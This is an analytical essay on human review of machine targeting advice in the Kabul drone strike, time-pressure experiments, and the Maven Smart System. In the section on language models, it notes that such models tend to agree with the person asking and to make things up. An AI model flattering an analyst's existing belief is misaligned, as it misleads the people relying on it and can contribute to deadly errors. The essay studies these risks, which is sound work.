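In Kabul in 2021, the drone crews had a whole working day with the view from above that Human Rights Watch had recommended in 2003. On 26 August, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was completing its evacuation. Commanders then received more than 60 reports of further threats within 36 hours, many of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled up.

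General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, gave the times below in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published.

| Local time | What the drones showed |
|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stops at the compound, and two men get out and take a bag from a third |
| 9:05 | It picks up another man with a bag |
| 9:35 | It reaches a second compound, and the three men go in |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs, then drive off at 11:22 |
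| 12:11 p.m. | The car stops at an office building until 1:27 |
| 2:00 | It returns to the second compound, where men later load the trunk |
| 3:47 | It leaves with four men |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | It drops off three of them, one at a time |
| 4:51 | It backs into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire missile hits it |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. The second compound held the group's office. He had picked up his employer's laptop, driven colleagues to and from work and filled water containers to take home. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children. The children were aged two to 16, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

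The Pentagon ordered an investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (Department of Defense, 2021) summarises it on one page ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). Said found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Through a lawsuit, The New York Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of an earlier Central Command investigation, which give more detail. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes them.

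### How the watch made the analysts surer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a machine to suggest the belief. In Kabul the belief came from matching a real warning to the wrong target. Said told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the failure was in tying it to "that house and that car", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The next day militants fired rockets at the airport from a site about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota.

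Once analysts had settled on Ahmadi's car, they took nearly everything they saw as further evidence. The bag he collected looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used a computer bag three days before. They judged a package to be explosives from its size and the care with which he loaded it. His "erratic route" matched what they knew of ISIS-K's methods for avoiding cameras. When someone quickly shut the courtyard gate behind him, one official thought that person was probably part of the plot.

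A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can use up a long watch. Suppose that at 9 a.m. there is a 20% chance that the car belongs to an attacker, which is odds of 1 to 4. Over the day the analysts see five things, such as a heavy bag or a detour, that an aid worker is just as likely to do as an attacker. These should leave the odds where they were. If the analysts treat each one as twice as likely for an attacker, the odds become

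$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2^5 = 8$$

or 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Five more such sightings would bring it to over 99%. The analysts would have learned nothing about the car, and the longer they watched, the more certain they would be. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind strikes like this one often "razor thin", and eight hours of video can be thin in just this way.

The hours of surveillance could help the analysts only if they saw something that would distinguish an aid worker from an attacker. The drones may have recorded such evidence at 9:35, when three men walked into an aid group's office. McKenzie's remarks imply that the military learned what the building was only after the strike, although it had more than seven hours to find out. The car's schedule might also have raised doubts, since the car collected a man in the morning, spent much of the day around offices and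 dropped people off in the late afternoon.

The long watch on Ahmadi's car also kept the drones from staying with any other white Toyota. McKenzie said that his forces had followed many other people that day but, with limited resources, none as closely as Ahmadi.

Members of the strike team saw a larger fireball than a Hellfire missile should produce and took it as confirmation that the car carried explosives. Central Command later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

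### Two minutes for the courtyard

McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he said that his forces had lacked the "luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life. Both statements are defensible, because the strike team had eight hours to work out whether the car was carrying a bomb but only about two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard. The car arrived there at 4:51 and the missile hit at 4:53.

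The team reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. Said found that careful study of the video showed evidence of a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. According to Khan, analysts who went through the footage frame by frame concluded within three hours of the strike that it had killed at least three children. More time with the same footage would therefore probably have helped here, though it would not have helped the pilots of 1991, whose infrared images of trucks were blurred.

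The CIA also had its own drone over the car, outside military control, and Khan reports that the agency saw children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. Communication was poor even within the military operation. The strike cell was in Qatar, and its supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat.

It is harder to judge whether the team could have waited. One participant told investigators that new intelligence had put the airport attack off until the next day. Others feared losing the car, which could have reached the airport within minutes, and they expected the courtyard walls to shield people in the street. The team acted as though it had only a few minutes to strike, but the target was a man's car parked at his home. Said was sympathetic, telling reporters that he had spent weeks on data the team had to digest in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of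 a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. If the car had carried a bomb, waiting could have killed people at the airport, but the intelligence about a delay gave the team at least some reason to take another ten minutes.

### Someone to argue against the strike

Said recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* describes the first as a "red team", someone assigned to play devil's advocate about what the intelligence means. In August 2022 the Pentagon released a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths, which included training on cognitive bias.

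Assigning an objector addresses the right failure in Kabul, where everyone following the Corolla was looking for signs of an attack and nobody had the task of working out what the day would look like if the driver were innocent. An objector might have asked by mid-morning who used the second compound. This need not delay a strike, because the objector can work while the others keep watching.

A red team can also become a formality. Colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and an objector who sees only the same video and labels as everyone else may have nothing to add except doubt. To be useful, the objector needs access to other sources and the authority to demand an answer before launch. Commanders also have to accept that a good objector will sometimes delay a strike on a real attacker.

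Said intended his recommendations for defensive strikes in cities under time pressure, and did not think they applied to ordinary counterterrorism strikes, for which analysts gather information over days. But they seem relevant to those strikes too. Watching for days gives a team time for better checks, but it also gives them more ordinary behaviour that they can misread as support for a mistaken belief.

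In the Mansur case, someone questioning the strike would have had little more than half an hour, but might have needed only to ask how anyone knew that Saddam was in that particular building. There was no good answer, and finding that out would have taken minutes. In Kabul, the same person could have spent the whole day checking the car and still missed the children, who mattered to the decision only once Ahmadi had pulled into the courtyard. A check for civilians has to start when the team knows where the weapon will land, so at 4:51 p.m. the eight hours already spent on the car could not count towards it.

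## Experiments on checking a machine's advice under time pressure

The team in Kabul had about two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard. Nobody can rerun that strike with ten minutes to see whether the team would have noticed the child, but experimenters can repeat a simpler task with many people. They give some volunteers less time than others, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. The main advantage of such experiments is that the experimenter always knows the right answer. But nobody dies if a volunteer gets it wrong, which limits what we can learn about soldiers from them.

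### A model of hurried decisions

People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The drift-diffusion model, a standard way to describe it, treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Suppose an analyst has to say whether a truck is a launcher or a tanker. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence to the total, more often for the right answer than for the wrong one. The analyst answers when the total reaches a threshold, a distance *a* from zero in either direction. If the total drifts towards the right answer at an average speed *v*, and the noise has unit size, then

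$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer and *T* is the average time the analyst takes. A deadline makes the analyst lower the threshold and so answer sooner, with less evidence.

The model can represent advice as a shift in the starting point towards the recommended answer. Suppose this shift is 0.5, whether the advice is right or wrong. The table uses *v* = 0.5 and gives time in seconds. These values are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them in an analyst.

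| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time without advice | 0.9 s | 3.0 s | 5.4 s |
| Correct without advice | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Errors without advice | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Errors after wrong advice | 54% | 21% | 8% |
| Errors after right advice | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Wrong advice doubles the error rate of the most hurried analyst, who is then wrong slightly more than half the time. It raises the error rate of the most patient analyst by only three percentage points, because that analyst collects enough evidence to outweigh the initial bias from the advice.

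Correct advice also helps the hurried analyst most. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the hurried analyst's overall error rate falls from 27% to about 15%, and the patient analyst's from 5% to about 3%. The machine alone would be wrong 10% of the time, so the hurried analyst using it does worse than the machine would alone, while the patient analyst does better.

Looking longer improves accuracy only if the evidence points the right way. If a launcher and a good dummy look the same in an image, the drift rate *v* is zero, and an analyst working without advice is right half the time, no matter how long they look. In Kabul, where analysts read ordinary errands as signs of an attack, the drift was in effect negative. With *v* = −0.5, an analyst who waits until the evidence reaches a threshold of 3 is wrong 95% of the time.

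### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

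After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten real rounds. In the five easier rounds, they had ten seconds and saw an aircraft with its features partly hidden. In the five harder rounds, they had seven seconds, and a feature could be hidden entirely. They gave a first answer, usually received advice from a supposed teammate, and could then keep or change their answer.

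The advice varied in three ways. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and the advice was either right or wrong. These eight combinations, plus a control with no advice, made nine conditions.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser had been tested extensively, they changed most often for a human, but when testing was unfinished, they changed more often for an AI. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

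Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index, then estimated how likely someone at each level was to change an answer after receiving AI advice. The chance was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25% and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

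However, the rate at which people changed their answers is a poor measure of either bias, because it counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong alike. A smaller analysis of what the changes achieved is more useful. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the relevant changes were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. This fits the claim that knowledge helps people use the advice well.

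These volunteers were also poor at telling the aircraft apart to begin with. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, where guessing would have produced 50%, so they had little basis for overruling advice from anyone.

People changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them three seconds less. We cannot tell whether the shorter time limit had any effect, because the visibility of the aircraft changed with it and the harder rounds always came second. When a feature that someone needs is completely hidden, a full minute with the image may be no better than seven seconds.

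### The same test at West Point

To test whether soldiers do better than the public, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. Of the 529 cadets they invited from a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part in return for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

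For their main comparison they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could confirm the answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after right advice from the AI | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all rounds and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. By both measures, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the public.

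One reason may be that they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public group. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may miss part of the difference in skill.

The researchers think military training and education in AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets had also chosen a military career and won places at a selective academy. A fairer test of training would compare cadets at the start and end of their course.

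The bottom row of the table must include many rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues call the row algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets and the public reject good advice about equally often. But if half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice, cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of about 258 such rounds. For all 229 to be rejections, almost nine in ten of their first answers would have to have been wrong, and people who scored 77% in practice surely did much better than that.

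The researchers warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. I would add that the 45% figure is almost no guide to how often either group rejected good advice.

Another result favours the cadets more clearly. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. The public group changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. A commander would want a reviewer to give more weight to a tested adviser than to an untested one, provided that the label is accurate.

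### Changing only the time

To isolate the effect of time, an experiment has to give people the same task and advice under different deadlines. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* with a logic puzzle about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and people had to choose the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

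In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of the conditions had no visible clock. In the other half, people saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out. The timers put pressure on people to hurry, but they could go over the 60 seconds. Some people got no advice, some saw it with the puzzle, and others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three.

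| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no clock | 86 | 66% | |
| No advice, clock | 44 | 51% | |
| Advice first, no clock | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice first, clock | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, time pressure raised the rate of following poor advice from 41% to 59%, but their accuracy score fell by only three points because the AI's good recommendations made up for most of the errors caused by haste. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would have concluded that people could do the job in little more than half the time with almost no loss of accuracy, and would have missed that they were catching far fewer of the machine's mistakes.

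This matters in targeting because the human check exists mainly to catch those mistakes. It also means that a good average record is weak evidence that the check works, since a team that approves everything will have a good record for as long as its software does.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a less clear result. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Those who saw the advice first followed poor advice 51% of the time without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had worked under the clock kept up their fast pace after it disappeared. If analysts behave the same way, a team that rushes through urgent targets in the morning may also rush a target in the afternoon that could have waited.

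*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a task closer to watching drone video. In it, 129 people saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. After answering, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

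People changed their verdict in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. They changed it more often after two seconds partly because their first answers were worse, which left more errors for a good system to correct. With the system's help, their final answers were 77.6% correct after the shortest look and 79.8% correct after the longest.

Those scores are well below the 92.3% that anyone could have reached by copying the system every time. Hua and colleagues' counts imply that people whose first answer was wrong accepted the system's correction only about half the time. This is much better evidence of algorithm aversion than the West Point figure, because here people rejected advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

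Participants also accepted many of the system's mistakes. When it was wrong, its advice reduced the share of correct answers by a relative 31% after a ten-second look, 45% after five seconds and 44% after two. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People resisted the system's advice about half the time when it was right and often accepted it when it was wrong, so their resistance did little to separate good advice from bad.

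When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of the trials in which they had been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those in which they had felt definite about their own answer. A longer look can protect against bad advice by making people surer of their own view. This was the only way extra time could help in this experiment, because the photographs vanished before the advice appeared and nobody could go back to check.

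### When a longer look does not reduce reliance

Some experiments have found no link between time pressure and dependence on the machine. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per bag. For half of the bags, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. The five-second group was less accurate than the ten-second group (83.7% versus 90.4%) but did not depend on the aid more.

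The aid slightly lowered people's scores, from 88.3% to 86.3%, which is less surprising given that they were better at the task than the aid was. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their deadline was also milder than those in earlier studies that found more reliance. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that people rely on a machine under time pressure when it clearly does better than they can in the time available.

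People in the study uncovered each image a small patch at a time, so the researchers could record how much of it they had searched. A search can end once a knife is found, but confirming that a bag is safe requires looking everywhere in it. Under the tighter deadline, people searched less of the safe bags before clearing them, and the extra errors were mostly missed weapons. A reviewer checking that no child is in a courtyard has the same kind of task, and a deadline cuts short the search needed to justify that conclusion.

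There is less evidence from simulated military tasks, and it is older. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, varying the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not, much as the head-start model predicts.

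In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people acted as strike planners who had to match missiles to missions, and the experimenters changed the timing requirements near the end. The planners used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. Using automation more often may be a sensible way to cope with the extra work if the planner still checks the result, so it is not in itself a bias.

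Military exercises come closer to real targeting than any of these experiments, but public accounts of them tend to leave out the most useful numbers. The Royal Australian Air Force summarises a recent US Air Force exercise in which AI recommended targets to speed up decisions and reduce the mental load on staff. The exercise found that human judgement complemented the machine's output, but one would need to know how many bad recommendations people received, and how many of those they approved, to tell whether they caught its errors.

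Time pressure probably makes people follow bad advice more often, at least when the advice comes first and the machine is usually better than they are. The size of the effect is uncertain. Nearly all of these volunteers were novices deciding within seconds, so a commander cannot use the results to predict how many more errors would occur if a review shrank from ten minutes to three.

Better software may not solve the problem by itself. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen the software identify 200 trucks correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, and little recent practice in noticing its mistakes. The total number of errors may still fall, because more accurate software makes fewer mistakes to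 catch.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The remedy with the most direct support is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed poor advice 44% of the time when they answered first and 59% of the time when they saw the advice first. The likely reason is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner.

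Rieger and Manzey (2022) ran two luggage-screening experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that gave people either 4.5 or nine seconds per image. When the automated aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter time hurt their performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only those working without an aid. But the person and the machine together still mostly did worse than the machine alone.

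Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the machine's advice took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, so one person could finish about 65 puzzles an hour instead of 88. A command that adopts this method without adding reviewers would have to make fewer decisions, or shorten each review and lose some of the benefit. The method also protects only partially, because the people matching faces and identifying aircraft answered first too, and wrong advice still changed many of their answers.

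Swaroop and colleagues examined whether having only some people answer before seeing the advice could save time. They divided people into those who tended to follow poor advice and those who did not, a habit that stayed fairly stable through the session. Answering first raised the first group's accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The second group did about as well either way and was usually faster with the advice in view. The analysis was exploratory and done after the fact, so the result needs a fresh test, but it suggests that a command could measure its reviewers' habits and slow down only those who need it.

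Showing the advice only some of the time can backfire as a way to keep people alert. Without a time limit, people in the mixed group who saw advice alongside the puzzle followed poor advice more often than people who always got it that way. With a time limit, this difference disappeared.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the review is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Cutting the time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance, while cutting the time for the final decision usually made people rely on the advice less. With little time to reconsider, they may have kept their first answer, which would protect them from bad advice but also stop good advice from correcting their mistakes.

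This remedy would be hard to apply in a targeting cell, because a reviewer who receives only trucks that software has flagged as launchers already knows how the software classified them, even if the screen hides the label. To get an independent answer, the cell would have to mix in trucks that the software had not flagged, and reviewers would spend part of their time on those. The mix would also show the command how often its reviewers mistake an ordinary truck for a launcher.

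Another approach is to keep the person's and the machine's judgements separate until the end. Hua and colleagues point to research in which a formula combined separate decisions by people and algorithms and did significantly better than either alone. Because the person decides separately, the machine's mistakes can't influence their judgement. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes, which is far from certain when both are assessing the same infrared image of a truck. The formula, rather than the reviewer, would also make the final decision, which armed forces that promise human judgement over each strike may be unwilling to accept.

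### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two cases in which US forces shot down the wrong aircraft show how serious both kinds of error can be. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. They treat the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

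During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three allied airmen in two accidents, one of which destroyed a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents in part to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its friend-or-foe system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The machine made the first error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped that error go uncorrected.

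Telling crews to trust their systems more might have saved the airliner, and the opposite instruction might have saved the Tornado, but neither is much use to a crew that doesn't yet know which situation it is in. A source of information outside the disputed display, and enough time to consult it, could help in both situations.

The Patriot case also involves people who were not at the console. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures call for personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from operator bias. Where a unit normally accepts the automated setting, extra seconds will help only if its operators know they are supposed to use them to question it.

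## Maven Smart System: machine detections and human acceptance

The Patriot crews of 2003 had to decide whether to trust a machine's classification of a single aircraft, but users of Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, can face that kind of decision dozens of times an hour. This decision-support system brings intelligence together on one screen, marks possible targets and helps staff arrange strikes on them. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from a claim by Palantir, which develops the platform, that the number doubles every six months. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

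The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project's purpose from the start was to speed up the kill chain, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Officials presented the project as an intelligence tool. It still produces image-recognition models, and Maven Smart System is the platform that shows their results alongside other intelligence. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the platform become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

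### From yellow box to strike order

The platform takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS cites Manson's finding that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems and received some of the material as printouts from terminals in different places.

Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures first search the images and video. When a model detects a possible target, a yellow box with a label appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst then validates or rejects the label. At this step, the analyst can point out that the truck beside the farm building, labelled a "launcher", is a tanker.

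If the user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the software also sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

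People can therefore stop a mistaken detection when they validate the label, select the target or approve the strike. The analyst who validates the label is probably the most important, because the request reaches the approving officer with a validated label and a matching weapon, which gives the officer less reason to check again what is in the box. The weapon ranking doesn't help identify the object, since neither fuel nor distance depends on whether the truck is a launcher.

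The analyst can see the image, the box and the label, and switch to other sensors on the same map, which also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. This is an improvement on 1991, when F-15E crews had to identify trucks from one infrared display. But the analyst may have little idea why the model put a box around this truck and not the next one. Without an explanation to check, the analyst can only look at the picture and form a separate opinion, which takes longer than accepting the detection.

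Analysts can accept or reject only the objects that the software has drawn a box around. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take some 31,000 analysts. No human will ever look at most of what the software passes over. Missing people near a target matters more than missing a launcher, which may turn up on another sensor. If the model puts no box around a child in a courtyard, an analyst used to looking at boxes may miss the child too.

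A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

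The vehicle was real, so a test of the detector would have counted this as a success. But the commander needed to know whether the men inside were a threat, and image recognition could not determine that.

### What language models add

Maven could detect and rank targets before it had a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude, the Anthropic model added later, as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. An analyst can ask about the battlefield in ordinary language and get a summary and some possible courses of action. Language models also help with paperwork, such as checking which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

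This description may understate the model's risks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An analyst can compare one yellow box with the picture inside it, but there would be no single picture to check if the model's output were that 3,000 detections suggest a missile unit moving north. The analyst would have to go back to a sample of the detections, and if many of those are wrong, the pattern may be wrong too.

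Language models also tend to agree with the person asking (sycophancy). The analysts in Kabul had already decided that Ahmadi's car was a threat, and an assistant that agreed with them would have been worse than having no assistant. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that the US military knows about sycophancy and the models' tendency to make things up, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

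DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise that tested other planning software, gives some idea of how much checking fast output creates. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI Writes Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that people wrote three strike plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If a planner needed two minutes to test each one, testing all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the people took to write their three. The software may still be useful because it offers more plans to choose from, but its writing time is a poor guide to how soon staff could safely act.

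Claude's future in Maven is doubtful. In 2026, Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of its models and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. By November, Anthropic had no current contract with the Pentagon, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI did, according to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*. CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven.

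### Seconds per decision

The best-known figures on Maven's speed come from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but the corps and the developers kept revising the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that about 20 people eventually matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. A corps officer told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in 2024 that passing a target now took less than a minute.

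Both cells could handle targets quickly, but we don't know how often either was right. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, and the comparison doesn't include an error rate. The Iraq cell has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history, yet in that same war all fifty quickly planned strikes on Iraqi leaders failed to kill their targets. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so they don't show how the 20 people would have handled a house full of unidentified people.

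Army leaders hope to go further. Probasco describes their vision of firing units making 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. To turn a rate like this into time for each decision, we also need to know how many people share the work:

$$t = \frac{3600\,n}{r\,k}$$

Here *t* is the average number of seconds each person has for a decision, *n* is the number of people, *r* is the number of decisions an hour and *k* is the number of people who must review each one. If 20 people make 1,000 decisions an hour and only one person reviews each, that person has an average of 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst, a collateral damage specialist, a lawyer and a commander must all review each one, the average falls to 18 seconds. A single commander who approves all 1,000 has 3.6 seconds for each.

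Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. More recently, according to GZERO Media, she has said that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

| Reported rate | What it counts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | One officer's approvals without Maven | 120 seconds each |
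| 80 an hour | The officer's approvals with Maven | 45 seconds each |
| 1,000 an hour | The Army's goal, if 20 people shared it | 72 seconds each |
| 1,000 a day | Maven's capacity before language models | One target every 86 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | Maven's capacity with language models | One target every 17 seconds |

The 17 seconds, like the three minutes per target in Iran, are only the gap between one target and the next. With 100 people on duty around the clock and one person to a target, 5,000 targets a day would leave nearly 29 minutes for each. With 20 people, it would leave just under six. The Army's hourly goal is much more demanding, since 5,000 targets a day is about 208 an hour.

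An average also doesn't show how the officer divides the time between targets. Suppose that 70 of the 80 targets are easy and take 15 seconds each. That leaves 42.5 minutes for the other ten, or more than four minutes each. An officer who spends 45 seconds on every target has the same average but may do a much worse job on the difficult ones. The officer has to know which targets are difficult to divide the hour well, and a detector that gives high confidence scores to wrong detections will make some difficult targets look easy.

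A drop from 120 seconds to 45 also does not have to mean less checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If the targeting officer's two minutes were divided the same way, only 3.6 seconds went to judgement. With the data already on the screen, 45 seconds would then allow more than 12 times as long for judgement.

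Cukor was giving a rough impression of intelligence work in general, so the 12 shouldn't be taken literally. A less ambitious version of the argument is that if the officer used to spend less than 45 seconds of the two minutes (37.5%) judging the target, Maven could leave more time for judgement while still more than doubling the pace. This seems quite possible to me arithmetically, but whether it happened depends on what the officer did with the 45 seconds.

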